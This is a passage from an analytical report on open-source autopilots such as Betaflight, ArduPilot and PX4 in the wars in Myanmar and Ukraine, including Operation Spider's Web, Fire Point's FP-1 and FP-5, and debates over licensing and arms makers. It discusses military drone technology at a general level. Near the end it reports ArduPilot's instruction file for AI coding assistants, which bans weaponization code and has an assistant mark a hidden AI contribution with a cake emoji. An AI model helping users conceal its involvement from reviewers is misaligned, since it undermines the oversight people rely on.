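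Neither measure explains why the army's own strikes increased. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Burma's Quest for Drone Supremacy* recounts that the army tried for years to develop drones and achieved little. From early 2024 it bought thousands of Chinese ones instead, and in July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare, with Chinese and Russian help, to train its units. It also appears to have copied rebel designs. In October 2024 it attacked a Karen headquarters near the Thai border with one-way attack drones that shared the design and specifications of rebel models, though ACLED thinks both sides may have worked from the same outside sources.

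Published knowledge had given the rebels a lead of about three years. The army could use the same knowledge once it took small drones seriously, and it had far more money. Su Mon Thant told DW that when the resistance was trying to get two drones in three months, the army could order a thousand from China at once.

### Parts, new suppliers and the fighting in 2026

The rebels responded to the Chinese limits by buying parts instead of complete drones and looking for suppliers outside China. They also had people searching electronics markets in southern China, according to Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies at the National War College in Washington. He told DW that Beijing had slowed their purchases but "certainly didn't stop" them. Groups that could already assemble drones were better placed to adapt than those that had always bought them finished.

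The rebels adapted less well to jamming. In Ukraine, both sides had begun to steer FPV drones through a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot affect. Arnold found no similar shift in Myanmar, even during 2025, and thought the resistance had grown somewhat complacent, repeating the same tactics. The resistance was also divided into hundreds of groups. Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* says this decentralisation encouraged new tactics but made large, coordinated operations harder.

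Between June and August 2025 the army recaptured several important towns and reopened main roads. Drones were only part of the reason. The army had also conscripted tens of thousands of men and carried out many more air strikes, and some of the strongest ethnic armies had stopped advancing once they controlled their home regions. In August, rebels still held most of the towns the army had lost in 2024.

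As of 2026, neither side has won this contest. In June, resistance drones hit an army transport helicopter in Magway, a region in central Myanmar. The Midgard OSINT Review (2026), in *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*, finds repeated attacks of this kind in three regions since 2024, though it has low confidence in the individual damage claims. The helicopters supply isolated garrisons and must land in predictable places, where a drone costing a few hundred dollars can reach them.

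The stronger rebel groups now also use jamming and related methods. In September the Arakan Army, an ethnic force from western Myanmar, used electronic warfare to bring down the junta's strike and supply drones near a besieged air defence base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*.

The army is still adding weapons and training. It practised anti-drone warfare with Russian troops in July. Resistance officials told Karen News that on 7 November the army began using FPV attack drones south of Myawaddy, on the Thai border, after Thailand complained about stray artillery shells (*Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026).

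### Whether the rebels' use was misuse

Few people would hesitate to call the Islamic State's bombing a misuse of consumer drones, but observers disagree about Myanmar's resistance. The military government classes the People's Defence Forces as terrorists. Geopolitical Monitor's article calls for Western governments to recognise the ethnic resistance and send it weapons, including anti-aircraft weapons. Arnold regards the war as a national uprising against dictatorship and concludes that drones helped people who previously could not resist.

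Which side misused drones depends on what makes a use wrong. If misuse means taking up arms against the authorities in power, the rebels misused drones and the army did not, though many people would reject that test here because the army itself took power by force. The army's record is much worse if misuse means killing civilians. ACLED attributes at least 191 deaths, at least 158 of them civilian, to army drone strikes up to mid-2025. The rebels' drones have harmed civilians too, as at the monastery in Muse, but ACLED gives no comparable total for rebel strikes.

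## Ukraine and Russia: from racing drones to long-range weapons

Nobody has identified the autopilots in most of the drones that armed groups flew over Syria and Myanmar. The evidence from Ukraine is much better, because analysts and soldiers have examined wrecks, screen recordings and modified copies of the software. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, free autopilot code has helped pilots fly racing drones into tanks and quadcopters into strategic bombers. The evidence is weaker for larger weapons, but the code may also steer a six-tonne cruise missile.

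### Racing drones and Betaflight

FPV drones entered the war when soldiers who had raced them as civilians began to attach warheads to them. They weigh a few pounds and fly 10 to 30 kilometres, according to Vernon's *Fighting for Survival*, and by 2025 a typical one cost less than $500 to assemble. According to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, the Ukrainian army uses drones widely because they are cheap and easy to produce. The Ukrainian government hoped drones would offset Russia's advantage in artillery.

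By June 2025 Ukraine and Russia were each making "low millions" of small drones a year, according to European Security & Defence (2025). Ukraine alone planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones that year. In November RUSI (2025), a defence research institute in London, reported that Ukraine planned to buy millions more FPV and interceptor drones. RUSI had estimated earlier that year that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. The estimate excludes human casualties and includes quadcopters that drop bombs as well as FPV drones.

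A master sergeant in the Swedish armed forces, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, found that an "overwhelming majority" of drones on both sides rely on open-source programs such as Betaflight and ELRS. Betaflight runs on the flight controller, and ELRS carries the pilot's commands over the radio. He gives no count, but he has followed the software closely enough to track individual versions.

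Betaflight keeps an FPV drone steady, even with a two-kilogram warhead attached, but the pilot still has to find the target and fly the drone into it. Vernon puts operator skill first among the things that make these drones effective, followed by communications and logistics. He also lists reliable control links and a lack of production defects.

### Russian versions of the same code

By default, these programs follow peacetime radio rules and stop a drone's motors to bring it down if it loses contact with its pilot. Neither behavior suits a battlefield full of jammers, and Russian programmers could change both because they had the source code.

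The best-documented effort came from a group that began by collecting donations for Russian units. In 2024 it started modifying ELRS to withstand Ukrainian attempts to jam or take over the radio link. The group called its version "Totalitarian" and released a "Totalitarian Betaflight" to go with it. The radio software went from version 5.2 to version 10 in about a year. The group released updates monthly or even fortnightly, apparently in response to reports from the front, and knew which version worked best in which area.

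Fast changes created safety risks. One change meant to keep drones in the air also stopped operators from switching off the motors, and some people were injured. The original developers had deliberately included the ability to switch off the motors as a safety feature.

The Swedish author counted at least 25 different builds, excluding Ukrainian ones, and about four received regular updates during 2025. The group has also modified INAV, a related free program that can fly planned routes. When the official Betaflight project added functions that hold a drone's position and height, Russian programmers began to explore those too. Armies therefore benefit from improvements that volunteers continue to make for hobbyists.

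### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russia's bomber fleet with small quadcopters launched from lorries parked near the air bases. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The lorries carried the drones in wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control. Ukraine said it launched 117 drones. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, lists five target bases, but the attack on one failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

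The pilots were in Kyiv, according to a Ukrainian news agency, UNN, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting. They controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes a small computer on each drone that linked the autopilot to a camera and a mobile modem.

The autopilot was ArduPilot. Control footage released after the attack showed Mission Planner, ArduPilot's ground-station program, with waypoints on the map. ArduPilot had probably been used in the war before. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* reports that Russian forces had already found traces of it in a captured "Baba Yaga", a large Ukrainian bomber drone with six rotors.

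A mobile network can carry live video over thousands of kilometres, but it adds a delay. If the pilot's response reaches the drone half a second after an event appears on screen, a drone travelling at 10 metres per second has moved 5 metres, and one travelling at 40 metres per second has moved 20. A racing pilot who uses Betaflight in the usual way corrects the drone's lean continuously, so a delay of that length could easily cause a crash. With ArduPilot, the pilot can choose where to go and leave the balancing to the software, which CSIS notes can hold heading and height between commands.

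The footage fits this account. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops small autonomous drones, studied it in *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025), written for the legal website Lawfare. The drones moved at about 10 metres per second, though he believed their frames could reach 40, and one landed on an aircraft's wing. He considered this normal for a person steering over a slow connection, and concluded that ArduPilot had probably flown the drones to a final waypoint, where the pilots took over.

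Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) states that ArduPilot let the drones continue along their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. The SBU made a stronger claim in a statement quoted by Janes. It said that some drones lost contact and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that each warhead then went off automatically on contact with its target. The statement does not give the number of drones that lost contact.

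An autopilot can follow a stored route to a parked bomber without artificial intelligence in the modern sense. The SBU may have been describing an ordinary autopilot mission, although GPS errors of a few metres would have made it hard to hit a chosen part of an aircraft. Or it may have meant a separate program that recognised the target through the camera.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Ukrainian teams reportedly studied old Soviet bombers in museums to find their weak points, and CSIS thinks the results were probably used to train image-recognition models for the drones. The SBU's pictures show that planners had marked particular points on the aircraft, and later footage shows drones hitting them. Skilled pilots with the same pictures could have hit those points unaided, and CSIS acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike.

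Weaver found nothing to support claims that the drones were fully autonomous. He pointed out that autonomous drones could have taken off 20 at a time and overwhelmed the defenders, but these took off at intervals. He added that fixed-wing aircraft would have been a better choice for autonomous flight, because they fly much further on the same energy and it would no longer matter that people find them hard to steer. This is a convincing argument that the drones didn't choose their own targets, but it doesn't rule out software that helped a pilot in the last few seconds or took over when the link failed.

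### How many aircraft Ukraine hit

The SBU says the drones destroyed 41 aircraft, a third of Russia's strategic aviation. CSIS repeats a similar figure, more than 40, and cites Ukrainian sources for the share of the fleet.

Independent counts are much lower. Janes compared satellite images from before and after the attack and matched them with video of individual strikes. It concluded that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. The 12 were seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport aircraft. Weaver, writing six days before Janes, gave a confirmed minimum of 13, including one more Tu-95 than Janes counted. US officials estimated that about 20 aircraft had been hit and 10 destroyed.

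Counting all eight uncertain cases would bring Janes' total to 22, a little over half of Ukraine's claim. Some of the gap may come from counting hits as kills, since a small warhead can strike an aircraft without causing damage visible in satellite images. Even the lower figure is a serious loss for Russia, which had about 50 Tu-95s by Weaver's estimate and has built no new Tu-95s or Tu-22M3s since 1993. Each drone cost $600 to $1,000, according to CSIS.

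"That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," ArduPilot co-founder Chris Anderson wrote under footage of the attack, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Jason Short, another of its creators, sounded less pleased. "I just wanted to make flying robots," he wrote in a post quoted by The Verge Today's *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*.

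### The FP-1 drone and the FP-5 missile

The quadcopters in Spider's Web had to start within a few kilometres of their targets. Ukraine also has drones that fly to Russia by themselves. The best known is the FP-1, a propeller-driven one-way attack drone that costs about $55,000. Fire Point, a Ukrainian company formed in 2022, makes it. DroneXL (2026) reports that the company was building 200 drones a day by March 2026, at more than 50 sites so that no single Russian strike could stop production.

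Iryna Terekh, Fire Point's chief executive, told Janes in June 2026 that the FP-1 and the shorter-range FP-2 carried out about 60 per cent of Ukraine's deep strikes inside Russia. This is the company's own figure. UNITED24 Media's *How a Low-Cost Ukrainian Drone Became Russia’s Worst Long-Range Nightmare* had earlier credited the FP-1 with more than half of successful hits, based on reporting by a trade outlet that visited Fire Point's production line.

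*开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机”* (2026), an article in the Chinese industry newspaper China Aviation News, identifies a Cube Orange flight controller in photographs of FP-1 wreckage. This is one piece of evidence that the FP-1 uses an open autopilot, because the board normally runs ArduPilot or PX4. The Australian company CubePilot makes the board for civilian drones. It has three sets of motion sensors, which the software compares so that the drone can keep flying if one set fails. Dealers in Europe and America sell the newest version for about $220 to $280.

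The newspaper then reasons that the FP-1 "may" also run ArduPilot. It presents this as an inference, and the inference is sensible because a company that buys this board gets a tested autopilot with it. But Fire Point could have installed PX4 or its own software instead, and a photograph of the board does not show which program is on it.

Fire Point's chief designer, Denys Shtilerman, confirmed in an interview reported by Militarnyi's *CRPA Antennas and Cameras* that the company buys its flight controllers on the market. He said it has designed its own board and could switch at any time, but "there is no need to launch separate production". He was talking about hardware, and a board made in-house could run ArduPilot just as well as a bought one.

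The FP-5 Flamingo is a much larger weapon, a jet-powered cruise missile that weighs about six tonnes. According to Fire Point's figures, as given by Army Recognition, it has a range of up to 3,000 kilometres and carries up to 1,150 kilograms. Ukraine first used it in combat in August 2025. razomua.media's *FP-5 Flamingo* puts its hit rate over the following six months at 33 per cent, citing analysts who work from public evidence.

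China Aviation News also reports that the FP-5 uses ArduPilot, which is possible but unconfirmed. It attributes the claim to trade journalists who looked closely at the missile at a European arms fair in June 2026, but doesn't name them or their publications. Software is hard to identify by looking at a missile. A visitor might have recognised a CubePilot board or seen a familiar program on a screen, but either would be weaker evidence than the footage from Spider's Web.

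| Weapon | Reported range and warhead | Free autopilot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 10–30 km, about 2 kg | Betaflight, in most | A Swedish soldier's study of the software |
| Spider's Web quadcopter | Launched near the target, 1.6 kg | ArduPilot | Control footage, examined by Janes and Weaver |
| FP-1 | Up to 2,700 km, up to 60 kg | Probably ArduPilot or PX4 | A compatible board in wreckage |
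| FP-5 | Up to 3,000 km, up to 1,150 kg | Possibly ArduPilot | Unnamed journalists, at second hand |

Russia may use free autopilots in larger drones too. In March 2026 Ukrainian investigators found a Cube Orange autopilot board in the Klyn, a Russian attack drone, although export controls make the boards hard for Russia to buy in bulk.

### What the open code contributed

Open-source software probably contributed most to FPV drones, where small costs matter most. If a licence fee or a more expensive flight controller had added $100 to each drone, the price would have risen by at least a fifth. Ukraine would have paid an extra $450 million for the 4.5 million drones it planned to buy in 2025. The same $100 would hardly change the price of an FP-1, and even a flight controller ten times as expensive as the Cube Orange would raise it by less than 5 per cent.

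Some of this saving came from cheap hardware rather than free software, and the two effects are hard to separate. RUSI found that Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are everywhere in Ukraine's drones. But because Betaflight is free, any factory can sell a flight controller for FPV drones without writing software for it, and competition among those factories helps keep prices low.

Free code also made it easier for small workshops to start making drones. A new maker could start with an autopilot that hobbyists had tested for years and hire people who already knew it. The IT Ukraine Association's *Drone Firmware* advertises a 90-minute class that compares Betaflight, ArduPilot, PX4 and INAV, partly for engineers at military technology companies. Engineers can use what they learn about these programs at another company, which would be less likely if every maker had its own secret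 autopilot.

The makers had to manage without official help. In the ArduPilot forum thread *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW*, a user asked how the software coped with electronic warfare in Ukraine, and someone replying on the project's behalf refused to discuss military matters. The source code and manuals were already public, so the refusal probably didn't slow anyone down much.

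Both armies could also rely on the code remaining available. Nobody could have cut Russian users off from Betaflight, whereas Starlink, the satellite internet service, is still controlled by its owner. The defence analyst Sutton attributes the success of the FP-1 and FP-2 largely to small Starlink terminals, which let a pilot steer the drones in the last part of the flight, abandon an attack or choose another target. Russian forces did the same until they lost access to the service. This set them back, but they later achieved similar results by relaying radio signals from one drone to another.

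### What Ukraine had to supply itself

Open software was a small part of Spider's Web, which took 18 months to plan. The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence* describes how agents set up a false haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, rented premises near an office of Russia's security service, bought five lorries and hired drivers who did not know what they were carrying. They smuggled in 150 drones. The cabins needed their own batteries and solar panels to keep the drones charged, possibly through a Siberian winter. Some of that equipment was under sanctions.

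The SBU also developed an explosive charge for the operation, gave the drones several means of communication and used its best pilots. It got its agents out of Russia before the attack began. An armed group with ArduPilot and a hundred quadcopters would have had none of this. CSIS, which regards cheap open-source drones as an important new threat, still attributes the operation's success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics.

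The FP-1 also depends on parts and factories that nobody can download. Fire Point makes the warhead and most of the engine, according to Sutton. Shtilerman says that Ukrainian suppliers provide the cameras and jam-resistant antennas, and that more than 90 per cent of the drone is Ukrainian-made. The company had to spread its factories around the country while Russia was trying to destroy them.

### Whether a closed autopilot would have served

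For long-range weapons, a closed autopilot would probably have worked about as well. States had cruise missiles decades before hobbyists wrote ArduPilot, and a Ukrainian state design bureau had developed the Neptune anti-ship missile before the invasion. *Peklo to Palyanytsia* (Kuragina, 2026) lists a longer-range Neptune, the Flamingo and several other missiles that Ukraine now has. Fire Point says it already has a substitute for the board it buys. If ArduPilot and PX4 disappeared, the company would lose time and money but would very likely keep making FP-1s.

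The free software would have mattered more in 2022, when Fire Point was new. The students who created PX4 took about two years to get from a fresh start to the Pixhawk board, and they were not working under missile attack. A Ukrainian team with more money and engineers might have been faster, but even a one-year delay would have harmed a country at war. A new autopilot would also have had far fewer flight hours than the free one.

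Spider's Web is an intermediate case. The SBU needed an autopilot it could connect to a mobile modem, operate from another country and test in secret. ArduPilot already supported such data links, and the agency did not have to ask a supplier for anything. Weaver estimates that the electronics for a small autonomous drone cost roughly $200. With 18 months to prepare, an intelligence service could have commissioned its own software or adapted a commercial product, though involving a supplier would have added another party who might reveal the plan.

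A closed product would have been less useful than Betaflight. Both armies scout and drop grenades with DJI's Mavic quadcopters, which run closed software, and technicians alter large numbers of them so that they stop broadcasting their location. But the technicians first have to find a way into the software, and DJI can close it in the next update. A Betaflight programmer can start directly on a problem, such as a new Ukrainian jammer, and send out a revised version within weeks. A state could have provided its own autopilot for FPV drones and shared the code only with approved makers. That might have given Ukraine most of the benefits without publishing anything, but it would have needed an organised programme in the first months of the invasion, when volunteers were doing much of the work.

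Open code therefore probably saved Ukraine months or years at the start of the war, and it still makes FPV drones cheaper and easier to adapt. Russia got the same benefits. Ukraine may have gained more at first, because it had fewer guns and shells and so needed a substitute more. By 2025 each side was producing millions of small drones, and neither could keep the other from using the software.

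## ArduPilot and PX4: two answers to military use

Anyone can use ArduPilot or PX4 in war without permission from their developers, but the two projects have treated military users differently. ArduPilot's team promised not to help anyone build weapons. PX4's creator co-founded a company that has sold tens of thousands of guidance kits for attack drones, and PX4's documentation lists defence among the software's uses.

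### Why the GPL cannot rule out weapons

ArduPilot's licence, the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3*, grants "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program". Its conditions apply to people who change the program or pass it on, and none concerns what the program is for. People who pass ArduPilot on may not add restrictions of their own, and recipients may remove any that are added, so a line reading "not for use in weapons" would have no force. In ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)*, the team tells businesses they may use all its code "without any authorization or involvement from our team".

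The developers could not easily switch to a stricter licence either. Hundreds of people own the copyright in the parts of ArduPilot they wrote, so the team would need their consent or would have to replace their code. In the forum thread *ArduPilot and DroneCode*, one participant suggested that contributors sign an agreement allowing the project to change its licence later. Even with everyone's consent, a new licence would cover only new versions. The rights granted by the GPL are irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms, so an army could keep using the last GPL version and would miss only the later improvements.

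### ArduPilot's code of conduct

The team restricted its own members instead. Its code of conduct, issued on 2 January 2018, commits developers to "not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot" (ArduPilot, 2018). They must also try to find out the purpose of any work they have reason to think may end up in a weapon. Under the code, it is unacceptable to modify ArduPilot for weapons, or to knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it. Anyone who joins the development team accepts these rules. Maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version, can reject a contribution that breaks the rules and ban the person who sent it.

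Most of the document comes from the Contributor Covenant, a template that many software projects use to deal with harassment and insults. Those parts apply only in the project's own spaces or when someone represents it in public, but the weapons rule applies all the time. It also makes no exception for self-defence, so a Ukrainian developer on the team who built armed ArduPilot drones for his country's army in his spare time would break it.

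An undated forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, gives some idea of how the team applies the rule. A user had seen pictures of military drones, especially from the Middle East, that used Pixhawk boards and Mission Planner, and asked whether the developers knew. One replied that the team had voted some years earlier to keep the project and its core developers out of armed systems. Beyond that, he wrote, "we cannot do much other than not supporting them and not advertise them". He acknowledged that people were using ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts.

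The other replies show that the community was divided. One poster praised ArduPilot's role in the R18, an armed Ukrainian drone that he saw as defending civilians. Another asked for the thread to be closed so that people would stop listing ways to weaponize the software.

The rule is hardest to apply to features with both civilian and military uses. The developer admitted that search-and-rescue equipment, which the project supports, can come close to being a weapon. Another poster said he had "always cringed" at ArduPilot's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because working out when to release them is the same problem as aiming a bomb. He had become selective about whom he helped. The team can reject code written specially for weapons, but an attack may not need such code. The Spider's Web drones used waypoint and position-holding features that volunteers had written for civilian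 aircraft.

The code of conduct has probably kept some weapons features out of the official version, and it denies arms makers free advice from the people who know the software best. An army can hire its own programmers, so losing that advice might hurt a small armed group more, though the group would still have several hundred pages of public manuals.

By February 2026 the team had extended the rule to AI coding assistants. ArduPilot keeps a file of instructions for them alongside its code, including "Never generate code that supports weaponization". Unlike the code of conduct's sanctions, this part of the policy comes with the software, and coding assistants commonly read such files before they start work. If a programmer downloads ArduPilot and asks an assistant to adapt it for an attack drone, the assistant may therefore refuse. But the GPL allows the programmer to delete the file first.

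The team seems to expect some users to hide an assistant's part in a contribution. If a user wants to do this, the file instructs the assistant to add a cake emoji to the description as a secret sign to the reviewer.

### The Dronecode split

Until 2016 ArduPilot and PX4 belonged to the same foundation, Dronecode, and shared much of their work. They separated over licences, and neither side's stated reasons involved weapons. But the split still affected which autopilot suited companies that wanted to sell closed military products.

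Chris Anderson, a co-founder of ArduPilot, chaired Dronecode. His slides about its plans (Anderson, 2014) arranged licences on a scale from "more viral" to "more monetizeable", with version 3 of the GPL at the viral end and BSD further towards the monetizeable end. A company that sold drones with its own features built into ArduPilot had to give customers the source code and a free licence to any of its patents that the code needed. Companies could avoid this by running their secret features on a companion computer, a second small computer connected to the flight controller.

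By 2016 Qualcomm and other firms were developing flight controllers that could do both jobs. *Dronecodeに何が起こったのか?*, an article on the Japanese trade site drone.jp, suggests that this made the GPL much more awkward for companies with valuable patents. It reports that Qualcomm especially wanted a change.

In March of that year 3D Robotics, Anderson's company, had stopped funding the ArduPilot community directly. On 28 August two directors who represented Dronecode's smaller members told those members that PX4 would replace ArduPilot as the foundation's main flight code, and Anderson confirmed it three days later. Dronecode said it made the change because ArduPilot's unclear version management burdened companies and the GPL no longer suited the technology. The highest-paying members, 3D Robotics, Qualcomm and Intel, had reportedly made the decision without consulting the smaller ones.

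ArduPilot's developers called this a "coup". In their account, the top members had an "overwhelming desire to be able to make a proprietary autopilot stack" and demanded that every project hand over its trademarks, accounts and web domains. PX4 agreed, but ArduPilot refused and left, although it had been the busier project. Anderson's slides list 13,347 code changes for ArduPilot in 2014, up to the time of his talk, and 9,080 for PX4.

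The argument was also about who controls a drone after it is sold. Version 3 of the GPL requires makers of consumer products to let owners install modified software if the maker can update it. In the forum thread about the split, one participant worried that relatives would sue the maker if a crop-spraying drone with altered software crashed into a school. Andrew Tridgell, one of ArduPilot's lead developers, replied that drivers can fit new brakes and carmakers have not responded "by welding the wheels to the car". He suspected that makers wanted locked software so they could decide who sold add-ons and push owners to buy new models. He would accept an unlocking step with plenty of warnings.

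Tridgell was thinking of repairs and abandoned products, but the same freedom limits what a responsible maker can do about misuse. If DJI's drones had run ArduPilot, their owners would have had the right to install a version without the no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria. A maker can use PX4 in a locked drone because the BSD licence doesn't require makers to let owners install modified versions.

PX4's *Licenses* requires code contributions to be under the BSD licence, with no further constraints on use. A volunteer therefore cannot attach a no-weapons condition, even to code they wrote themselves.

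The GPL would not have kept arms makers away, because a company that sold an ArduPilot-based missile would have to share the source code only with its customer. The BSD licence still suits such a company better, since it lets the company charge for updates without worrying that the customer will pass the code to a competitor.

### Auterion's weapons business

Lorenz Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in Zurich in 2017 to build a business on PX4. It is now headquartered in Arlington, Virginia. Its main product, AuterionOS, is a commercial version of PX4 that runs on the company's own boards. One of them, Skynode S, combines a flight controller with a computer that processes the camera's images. The board can guide an attack drone towards a moving target when jamming has cut the pilot's link.

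In 2025 the Pentagon paid $50 million for 33,000 of these "strike kits" for Ukraine, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. Meier said the company had shipped only thousands before. The price comes to about $1,500 a kit, at least three times what a typical FPV drone cost to assemble that year.

On 13 July 2026, Auterion (2026) announced a larger order. It and Skyfall, the Ukrainian company that makes the Shrike attack drone, were delivering 50,000 Shrikes equipped with Skynode S. Auterion said only that a European NATO country was paying. Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, identifies the country as Germany, citing a defence source. Resilience Media puts the contract at roughly €90 million, or €1,800 per drone if the sum covers both the drone and its kit.

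Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Auterion had already deployed about 40,000 units to Ukraine. The new order would bring the total to around 90,000, about 2 per cent of the FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 alone.

Auterion is also moving into heavier weapons through a joint venture with Airlogix, a Ukrainian drone maker. In April 2026 the venture won its first contract, for thousands of AI-guided strike drones. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion Airlogix Joint Venture secures German contract* calls the contract Germany's largest production order for heavy autonomous strike drones so far. The partners told Janes in February that they planned to build more than 5,000 aircraft a year. The factory is near Munich, so Ukraine had to permit the export of the Ukrainian designs.

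In a test in Florida that January, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to Auterion's account in Janes. The operator assigned the targets and authorised the use of force.

PX4 gave Auterion a tested autopilot to start from, and the BSD licence let Auterion sell a closed product built on it. But Meier had led PX4 from the beginning and could probably have founded a similar company with a closed autopilot. Military customers also pay for things that PX4 does not supply, including Auterion's boards, its targeting software and a company that takes responsibility for both.

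Auterion's engineers write a large share of PX4, so hobbyists benefit from the work of a company that earns much of its money from weapons. A volunteer who improves PX4's stability may also be improving an attack drone, and the only way to opt out is to stop contributing.

### American procurement

The US military was using free autopilots before Auterion existed. The Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's university in California, flew 50 aeroplanes at once, all running ArduPilot. A timeline by drone.jp dates the flight to August 2015, more than two years before ArduPilot adopted its code of conduct. The flight was unarmed research, so it would not clearly have broken the later rule, although a navy has military reasons to study how one team can control 50 aircraft.

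In 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose PX4 and MAVLink as the common software for its Blue UAS programme and hired Auterion to supply approved versions. The programme keeps a list of drones and parts it has cleared, so that government buyers can avoid Chinese products, which American law increasingly restricts.

ArduPilot reached the same buyers through hardware. Mortimer's *Cubepilot Hits Bullseye* records that the Blue UAS list included four CubePilot flight controllers and two of the company's satellite-navigation units in July 2024. These boards can run ArduPilot. The Pentagon checks their security and where the parts come from, and ArduPilot's developers have no say in what happens to a board afterwards.

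A place on the list can be worth a great deal to a small supplier. PX4's permissive licence and Auterion's support made adoption easy, but the Pentagon's acceptance of Cube boards suggests that ArduPilot's GPL licence was not a serious obstacle.

### Which customers the board makers accept

A company that sells flight controllers can refuse a customer, which the programmers cannot do. Holybro, a Chinese maker of Pixhawk boards, has a *Code of Conduct* that rules out sales for weapons, for systems that locate targets and for military drones of any kind. Holybro also refuses to sell to Russia, Belarus, Iran and several other places, including Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Customers have to acknowledge the restrictions before they buy. The ban on military drones has no exception for a country under attack, so Ukraine's army cannot openly order from Holybro.

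CubePilot, the Australian maker of the Cube Orange, takes the opposite position. In an April 2024 statement, printed in the sUAS News article *CubePilot Stands with Ukraine*, the company thanked the Australian government for including its hardware in an aid package and promised to "continue to support Ukraine's Armed Forces", though it would not give details.

Neither CubePilot nor Holybro controls a board after selling it. Ukrainian investigators found a Cube Orange in a Russian attack drone, although CubePilot supports Ukraine. A buyer can agree to Holybro's conditions and then ignore them, or buy through a dealer. A sales policy is more likely to hinder a factory that needs thousands of boards, because such a large order is hard to pass off as a hobbyist's. But the factory can buy compatible boards from many other manufacturers. Dronecode's website displays Holybro's products alongside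 Auterion's Skynode X.

CubePilot's choice has had a clearer effect than Holybro's, because Ukraine received hardware through an official channel. Holybro may have lost sales by refusing, but its refusal probably didn't stop a determined army from getting autopilots.

### The robot makers' pledge

In 2022 several robot companies made a public promise similar to ArduPilot's. One was Open Robotics, which maintained the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software for building robots. It wrote an open letter with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree, and pledged not to arm mobile robots or help anyone else do so. Its explanation appears in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

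Open Robotics said the letter put into writing a policy it had always had, so signing it did not change the organisation's own behaviour. It also said its permissive licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of ROS in weapons. The GPL would not have made this easier. The US Army had already started ROS-M, a version for military vehicles, and did not need Open Robotics' approval.

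The pledge could have more effect at a company such as Boston Dynamics, which sells finished robots and can ask customers how they plan to use the robots. Holybro is in a similar position, but its circuit boards are much easier to replace than a walking robot.

### Whether a licence should forbid weapons

Some programmers have banned military use in the licence itself. *New 'No Military Use' GPL For GPU* (Gasperson, 2006) reported that in August 2006 the developers of GPU, a program that let PCs share computing power, released it under a modified GPL with a "no military use" condition. They accepted that this conflicted with the definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) does not allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or "field of endeavor". According to the notes, which do not discuss weapons, the rule on fields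 of endeavor was mainly meant to stop licences from excluding businesses.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, thinks such bans would fail. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he points out that a licence depends on the state for enforcement. A government that wants to torture people will ignore the licence, and if the developer sues, the courts will dismiss the case to protect national secrets. In *podcast on non military use clause in gnu gpl*, a free-software advocate similarly doubts that people who are prepared to kill would respect a copyright licence. He adds that "military" is very hard to define. Anyone drafting a clause would have to decide whether it covered, for example, an army's rescue drone or a volunteer who repairs drones for soldiers.

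Stallman also worries that if many authors did the same, each of the hundreds of programs in a computer system could come with its own list of forbidden uses. A drone maker would have to check the lists for the autopilot, the ground station and every library they rely on. Stallman expects most users would give up and buy closed software.

Stallman's last objection is moral. He compares a program to a pen, whose maker should have no power over what people write with it, even if someone uses it to order a dissident's torture. He condemns wars of aggression but supports people who fight back, and he has encouraged armies to use free software because they can inspect it for hidden surveillance.

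Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-source organisation OpenUK, took a similar position after Spider's Web. Interviewed by Hamill (2025) for *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, she accepted that Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had. She said the open-source community leaves such judgements to lawmakers, and compared banning open source after a drone attack to banning knives after a stabbing.

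Supporters of restrictions reply that a rule can work even if no court enforces it. GPU's developers pointed to amateur radio, where the rules forbid commercial use and nearly everyone obeys. Coraline Ada Ehmke created the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights, and some AI developers now put use restrictions in their model licences. Critics can also object to the comparison with a pen, because an autopilot helps deliver a bomb in a way that a pen does not help anyone torture a prisoner.

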